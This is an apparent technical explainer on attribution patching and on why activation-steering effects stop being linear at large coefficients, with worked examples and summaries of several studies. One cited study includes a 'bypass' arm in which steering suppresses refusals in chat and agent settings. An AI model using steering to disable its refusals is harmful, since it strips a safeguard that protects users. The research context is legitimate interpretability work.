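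Plain attribution patching is still useful for screening because one backward pass covers every component. Exact patches of the highest-ranked components then remove the false positives. False negatives are harder to find because this step skips components with small estimates. *AtP* addresses this by patching random subsets of the remaining components and, for each component, comparing the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. If the effects are roughly additive, this gives an upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

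Taking smaller steps makes more sense when each gradient can be used for many components. A researcher can move all components together from their values on one prompt to their values on the other, and recompute the gradient at several points along the way. The number of passes then depends only on the number of points. Zhang and Wang report that a version of this method takes 4.9 seconds for the 32,491 connections in GPT-2, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single gradient. But the method divides up the effect of changing everything at once, so its estimate for one connection can differ from the effect of patching that connection alone.

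The circuits this joint version found recovered more of the model's performance than those found with a single gradient in all six combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested. On a second measure, which penalizes any difference from the full model's performance, its circuits did better in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B but worse on all three tasks in Gemma-2-2B.

No fixed number of steps works for every patch, because the steps have to be short compared with the narrowest boundary on the path. To detect steps that are too long, one can double the number of steps until the estimate stops changing. One can then repeat a few of the patches exactly, in the same direction and at the same tokens, to detect a mismatch like the one suspected on factual recall.

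Patching a larger component, such as a whole layer's output or the residual stream, also gives a longer step and larger errors, about 45% in Pythia-410M's residual stream. There are far fewer of these patches than there are neurons, so *AtP* suggests doing them exactly. On long prompts, a separate patch at every layer and token would take too many runs, so it suggests first patching whole blocks of components, then testing individual components only in the blocks with large effects.

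## Why steering with large coefficients leaves the linear range

A steering vector v with coefficient α moves the residual stream h by a relative step of t = α‖v‖/‖h‖. As α grows, a Jacobian's prediction of how later layers respond becomes less accurate because neurons cross the bend in their activation function, gated units multiply two changes, and normalization limits the response.

### One neuron behind RMSNorm

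Consider a GELU neuron that reads the residual stream through RMSNorm. Let v be perpendicular to h, and choose the neuron's weights so that its pre-activation is −1 when the stream points along h and 2 when it points along v. After a relative step t, the pre-activation is

z(t) = (−1 + 2t) / √(1 + t²)

At t = 0 the pre-activation rises at a rate of 2 and GELU's slope is −0.083, so the Jacobian predicts an output change of −0.17t. The table compares this prediction with the true change, and with the true change if we remove the normalization.

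| Relative step t | Pre-activation | True change | Linear prediction | True change without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.011 | −0.017 | −0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |
| 1 | 0.71 | +0.696 | −0.167 | +1.000 |
| 2 | 1.34 | +1.380 | −0.333 | +3.155 |
| 10 | 1.89 | +1.994 | −1.667 | +19.159 |
| Limit | 2 | +2.113 | none | none |

At t = 0.1, the linear prediction has the right sign but is about 50% too large. Beyond t ≈ 0.23 it has the wrong sign, because the neuron's input has passed through GELU's dip and its output is higher than at the start. Normalization contributes almost nothing to these errors. It starts to matter around t = 1, and by t = 10 it reduces the change to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

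A gated unit adds another error because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. Suppose a SwiGLU unit's gate follows the formula above and its linear value is (1 + 2t)/√(1 + t²), which starts at 1 and approaches 2. At t = 1 the unit's output rises by 1.27, while the Jacobian predicts a fall of 0.39. The effects of changing the gate and the value separately add up to 0.44. The other 0.83, about two thirds of the change, appears only when both change together. With normalization, the change in output approaches 3.8 as t grows, whereas without it the output would grow with the square of the coefficient and reach about 399 at t = 10.

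Normalization can also make a response rise and then fall. If a neuron's pre-activation is 2 along h and 1 along v, its pre-activation after steering is (2 + t)/√(1 + t²). This peaks at 2.24 when t = 0.5, returns to 2 at t = 1.33 and then falls toward 1. The peak occurs where h + αv is closest in direction to the neuron's weights, and a larger step turns the stream past that point. So v can raise a neuron's pre-activation at a small coefficient and lower it at a large one, even though v alone would give the neuron a positive pre-activation.

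### The part that stays linear

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the steered stream just before the final normalization is

h + αv + the outputs of all later layers

The term αv is exactly proportional to the coefficient α. Later layers may add a separate term that partly cancels it, as the Llama layers described earlier do, but αv still affects the logits through the final normalization and a fixed matrix.

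The stream's norm often grows with depth, so the final normalization usually distorts this copy less than the first normalization after the steering layer does. For example, if the norm grows fourfold after a perpendicular step of t = 1, the copy is 29% smaller than the linear prediction at the first normalization but only 3% smaller at the last.

A model's behaviour can therefore look linear in α while its MLPs respond nonlinearly. Suppose the direct copy of v adds 4t to a logit difference, and the GELU neuron from the table adds its own change in output. The linear prediction for the neuron has the wrong sign at t = 0.5 and t = 1, but the prediction for the total change in the logit difference is off by only 11% and 18%, respectively. The total change per unit of t rises from 3.9 at t = 0.1 to 4.7 at t = 1, which could easily go unnoticed in a noisy experiment.

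The direct copy's share of the effect depends on the vector. If a vector directly raises the logits of certain words, most of its effect may come from the copy, whereas the effect of a vector that activates a later circuit depends on the layers in between. A straight response curve could therefore mean either that the network is linear or that the copy dominates.

### Curved responses without curved layers

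Response curves can also bend when every logit is exactly linear in α. Softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, is enough to cause this. For example, suppose three tokens have these logits:

- token A: 3
- token B: 1 + α
- token C: −2 + 2α

The probability of B rises from 12% at α = 0 to 45% at α = 2.5, then falls back to 12% at α = 5. It rises at first because B's logit increases relative to A's, and then falls because C's logit increases faster than B's.

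Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in a simplified model with no MLPs or normalization after the steered vector, where the logits are a fixed matrix times h + αv. As α rises, the probability of most tokens increases to a single peak and then declines. The exceptions are the tokens with the largest log-odds, whose probability always rises, and those with the smallest, whose probability always falls. A token's log-odds measure how much more probable it is in contexts that show the target concept than in contrasting ones. The total probability of the target concept follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

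The probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller coefficients than those of tokens within it. There can therefore be a range of coefficients where the model's output already favours the concept but its predictions are not yet concentrated on a few tokens. The positions of the peaks depend on the prompt, so one coefficient won't suit every prompt equally well.

The proofs assume that the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly and that each concept is a separate set of tokens. No real language model meets these assumptions, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues still found the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models. Real transformers differ from the theory at very large coefficients because their logits stay bounded, so the probabilities need not concentrate on one token.

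The same theory suggests why small coefficients may do little harm. Under its assumptions, training has already minimized the cross-entropy on the training data (the average penalty for assigning low probability to the correct next token), so the cross-entropy has zero slope at α = 0 and then rises with the square of α. For small coefficients, the probability of a target token can rise in proportion to α, so the intended effect can grow faster than the damage. This argument does not depend on curvature in the network's layers.

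A curve of steering effect against coefficient that is sigmoid, or that peaks and then declines, therefore gives little information about an MLP's linearization error. Detecting that error requires comparing activations or logits with the values predicted by the linear approximation.

### Measured response curves

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in single-turn chat with steering in agents, which call tools over several turns. The experiments had a "bypass" arm, which suppressed refusals, and an "induce" arm. If behaviour changed in proportion to the coefficient in both settings, the ratio of the effects in the two settings would be the same at every coefficient. The ratio changed significantly in four of the five combinations of model and arm that Pinto could score. In the induce arm of Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 10 to 0.8.

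Pinto rejects a proportional response and fits a logistic curve with four parameters: the two end levels, the steepness and the midpoint. The midpoint is the coefficient at which the response is halfway between the two end levels.

| Model and arm | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agents | Agent midpoint divided by chat midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
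| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

The same coefficient can thus be below the midpoint in chat and well above it in an agent. The exact shape of the curves is less certain, because another S-shaped function fitted better than the logistic one in four of the five combinations tested. A response rate can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so the curves must flatten somewhat whatever happens inside the model.

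In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas, writing styles and imitations of public figures, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Behaviour scores typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily toward zero. A few behaviours, mainly formatting styles, benefited from stronger steering.

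The peak could have several causes. The probabilities of individual tokens can peak even when the logits change linearly, and normalization can turn the residual stream past the direction a neuron responds to most. The judge may also give incoherent text a low behaviour score, so the decline in that score would mostly reflect the decline in coherence. Bas and Novak's curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

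Even within a single sweep, the result depends on what is measured. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Gemma-2-2B along one sparse-autoencoder feature and collected 36 answers per coefficient to prompts such as one asking the model to pick a subject it enjoys. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer about being an AI and the answers written in the first person plural. The relative steps below assume a steering vector of length 1 and use the mean residual stream norm of 772.

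| Coefficient | Relative step | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers using "we" | Flagged as degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 0.52 | 3% | 100% | 14% |
| −200 | 0.26 | 61% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 0.13 | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 97% | 6% | 0% |
| +200 | 0.26 | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 0.52 | 56% | 0% | 14% |

As the coefficient becomes more negative, the share of disclaimers falls fairly steadily, by an average of 24 percentage points per 100 units. The use of "we" jumps by 81 points over the first 100 units and soon reaches its maximum. Of the two measures, only the share of disclaimers looks nearly linear. Positive coefficients up to +200 appear to do little, but disclaimers were already near their maximum and "we" near its minimum, so neither measure could have shown much change in that direction.

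The degeneracy figures are too low at both ends of the coefficient range, −400 and +400, because most answers there passed the automatic check despite being highly repetitive. Their type-token ratios (the number of distinct words divided by the total) were 0.24 and 0.35, compared with about 0.67 for coherent answers.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also reports the trade-off between target behaviour and text quality when steering a model toward seven modes of asking questions. Agreement with the target mode rises with the coefficient, but a combined score for fluency and format falls at large coefficients. Peak agreement is above 0.9 for four modes but only about 0.6 for one.

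### Extrapolating from a small coefficient

If behaviour were linear in α, one measurement at a small coefficient would give the coefficient needed for any larger effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Look Before You Steer*, where they steered toward refusal with sparse-autoencoder features at coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. For each feature, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the median was 3, and 11 to 12% of features did not produce that increase at any coefficient tested.

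If the response were linear, the change at a coefficient of 1 would determine this threshold coefficient up to the spacing of the grid. For 89 features at this layer, the rank correlation between the two was only −0.34. Measurement noise could explain much of this weakness. Refusal rates varied by 3 to 4 points between phrasings of the prompts, and a feature that needs a coefficient of 3 to gain 10 points would gain only about 3 points at a coefficient of 1 if its response were linear. Extrapolating from a small coefficient was unreliable here, but the correlation doesn't show whether nonlinearity or noise was responsible.

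The highest coefficients have a different measurement problem. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Repetitive text contains no such phrases, so it counted as a non-refusal. The search agreed with an independent judge 78% of the time overall, but only 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. They also filtered out degenerate answers, which made up about 24% of answers at layer 20. The phrase search and the filtering can both change the shape of a response curve even when the network responds the same way.

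In Pinto's data, one fitted curve was badly wrong for a similar reason. In the induce arm of OLMo-2-7B in agents, raising the coefficient from 30 to 43 reduced the response from 0.995 to about zero and the share of coherent outputs from 23% to 1%. The logistic curve was fitted through this drop, which put its midpoint at 37. This made it look as if agents needed a higher coefficient than chat, although the observed response first crossed 0.5 at a lower coefficient in agents. Pinto excluded this case from the main results. In nearly all of the other cases, the midpoint was clearly below the coefficient at which coherence fell by half, so behaviour changed before coherence collapsed.

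### When the direction is the problem

A steering vector can also fail at a coefficient that causes no unusual error in the MLPs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, using the usual mean differences between positive and negative examples as vectors. Steering worked reliably on some datasets, but on others the effect was negligible or reversed for many questions.

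Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. The same shift is therefore wrong for some prompts, which is a different problem from linearization error. A Jacobian might perfectly predict the effect of v on a prompt where v pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Reducing α would weaken that effect but not correct it.

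Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of positive and negative examples and the success of steering. This result may be compatible with Braun's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two studies may have measured separation differently. Bas and Novak describe their measure first as a difference in activations and later as a difference in behaviour scores. Braun used a discriminability index, which usually divides the distance between two group means by the spread within the groups. Two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap heavily, which would give them a low index.

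### Putting coefficients on a common scale

The midpoints in Pinto's table range from about 5 to 2,320 in chat. Dividing them by each model's residual-stream norm reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest from 479 to 22 across all the combinations in the table, or to 2.7 without Gemma-3-12B. So the relative step is a much better unit than the raw coefficient, but Gemma still differs from the other models' range by a factor of eight.

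Norms also don't explain why agents and chat differ. The residual stream's norm was 9 to 14% lower in agents than in chat, so the same coefficient gave a larger relative step, which should have made the midpoint slightly lower in agents for every model. But the midpoint was 21% higher for Llama and 38% lower for Gemma.

The effect of a given relative step also depends on the angle between v and the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pinto measured a cosine of −0.33 between the steering vector and the unsteered stream at the end of the chat prompt. At that angle, v cancels part of h, so a step of t = 1 turns the stream by 55°, compared with 45° for a perpendicular vector.

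The units of steering coefficients can be confusing. Khan and colleagues excluded layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B from their main analysis because the coefficients they tested made so many outputs incoherent. They attribute this to the layer's larger activation norm, about 188 compared with 75 at layer 22, which they say made the same coefficients apply about 2.5 times as much force.

Under the steering formula Khan and colleagues give, h + αv, a coefficient of 20 with a vector of length 1 would produce a relative step of 0.27 at layer 22 but only 0.11 at layer 24. If their code instead multiplied the coefficient by the norm of h, the relative step would be the same at both layers. Neither version gives a larger relative step at layer 24, so the norm alone doesn't explain the collapse. It may happen because layer 24 is close to the output, which leaves later layers little opportunity to correct the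 change, but Khan and colleagues didn't test this.

The length of v can change even when the coefficient doesn't. For a "vegan" persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors computed from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, and that the average difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples. If v became shorter, keeping the same relative step would have required a higher coefficient. Better estimates of the direction may still have helped, but testing this would require vectors of equal length.

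A more direct way to choose the length of a steering vector is to measure where the linear prediction fails. One calibration procedure draws random unit vectors vᵢ at one layer and uses the Jacobian J from that layer to a later one. For each candidate length R, it compares the true change at the later layer, Δ(Rvᵢ), with the linear prediction:

E(R) = Σᵢ ‖Δ(Rvᵢ) − R J vᵢ‖²

It then selects the R at which E(R) reaches 0.5, to find a length at which nonlinear effects are noticeable. The selected R is therefore not meant to lie inside the linear range.

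A derivative term of order k scales as Rᵏ. While the second-order term dominates the error, the squared error E(R) therefore grows as R⁴, so doubling the threshold raises the selected length by only 19%.

This sum depends on the number of vectors and the scale of the activations, so a threshold of 0.5 can mean different relative errors in different models. Dividing E(R) by Σᵢ ‖R J vᵢ‖² would make it comparable across models, and a threshold of 0.5 would then mean an error about 71% as long as the predicted change. The selected length also applies only to random directions, so a steering vector needs its own measurement.

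Another option is to calibrate the coefficient on the quality of the generated text. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches between 0 and 10 for the coefficient at which a method's answers reach a chosen average coherence, then compares how strongly different methods express a trait at that level. The search repeatedly halves the interval, so it relies on coherence falling steadily as the coefficient rises. Matching coherence makes the comparison fair in terms of text quality, but methods with equal coherence can have very different linearization errors.

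### Three kinds of failure

At a large coefficient α, the linear prediction can be wrong, the activation can be unlike any the model normally produces, and the text can degrade. All three become more likely as α grows, so they often appear together, but each can occur without the others.

A linear prediction can fail even when the new activation is ordinary. For example, the Jacobian can miss nearly all of the effect of a patch that moves an activation from one plateau to another. The patched-in vector is still one that the model produces, although it may not match the rest of the run.

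A linear prediction can be exact even for an activation that the model would never produce. Multiplying the residual stream by 100 gives it an abnormal norm, but the next RMSNorm removes that factor, as the Jacobian predicts. The scaling can still cause problems in later layers, because their outputs are now tiny compared with the stream.

Text can also stay coherent after the linear prediction becomes inaccurate. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's sweep, a coefficient of −200 gave no degenerate answers. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, a relative step of 0.26 causes an error of about 13% in the first normalization alone. The MLPs add their own errors, which the study did not measure.

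Steering can degrade text even when the linear prediction of the logits is exact. In the three-token example, that prediction is exact for every logit at any coefficient, yet at α = 10 token C has a probability of over 99.9%. A model that behaved like this at every position would keep repeating token C, whatever the prompt.

Small changes also compound during generation. Suppose steering gives each token a small, independent chance of sending an answer off course. Over 200 tokens, a 0.1% chance per token affects 18% of answers, and a 1% chance affects 87%. Coherence can therefore drop sharply over a range of coefficients where the change at each token is modest.

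The evidence linking unusual activations to degraded text is mostly correlational. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers Qwen3.6-27B at layer 32 toward honesty and compassion. When a fixed vector is added uniformly, the shift in activations grows steadily with the coefficient. At higher coefficients, cross-entropy also rises and a judge reports a greater loss of coherence.

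Two other methods in the same study shift the activations much less, with a measured shift close to zero for compassion, but their cross-entropy is still well above that of the normal, aligned model. The size of the shift therefore can't be the only cause of high cross-entropy, although it may explain the additional increase under uniform steering.

None of these steering studies measured linearization error and text quality in the same sweep, so it is unclear whether one predicts the other. Plotting both against α would not answer this, since any two quantities that grow with α will be correlated. Pinto ran into a similar problem when comparing two ways of estimating the shift between chat and agents. Across seven combinations of model and arm, a variable proposed to explain why the estimates disagreed had a correlation of 0.89 with the size of the disagreement. When Pinto expressed the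 disagreement as a fraction of the estimated shift, the correlation fell to 0.32 and was no longer statistically significant.

A better test would fix the relative step size and vary the direction and the prompt. For each combination, a researcher could measure the Jacobian's error, the steered activation's distance from ordinary activations, and the coherence of the resulting text. If the Jacobian's error contributes to degraded text, the combinations with the largest errors should produce the least coherent text, even after controlling for distance from ordinary activations.
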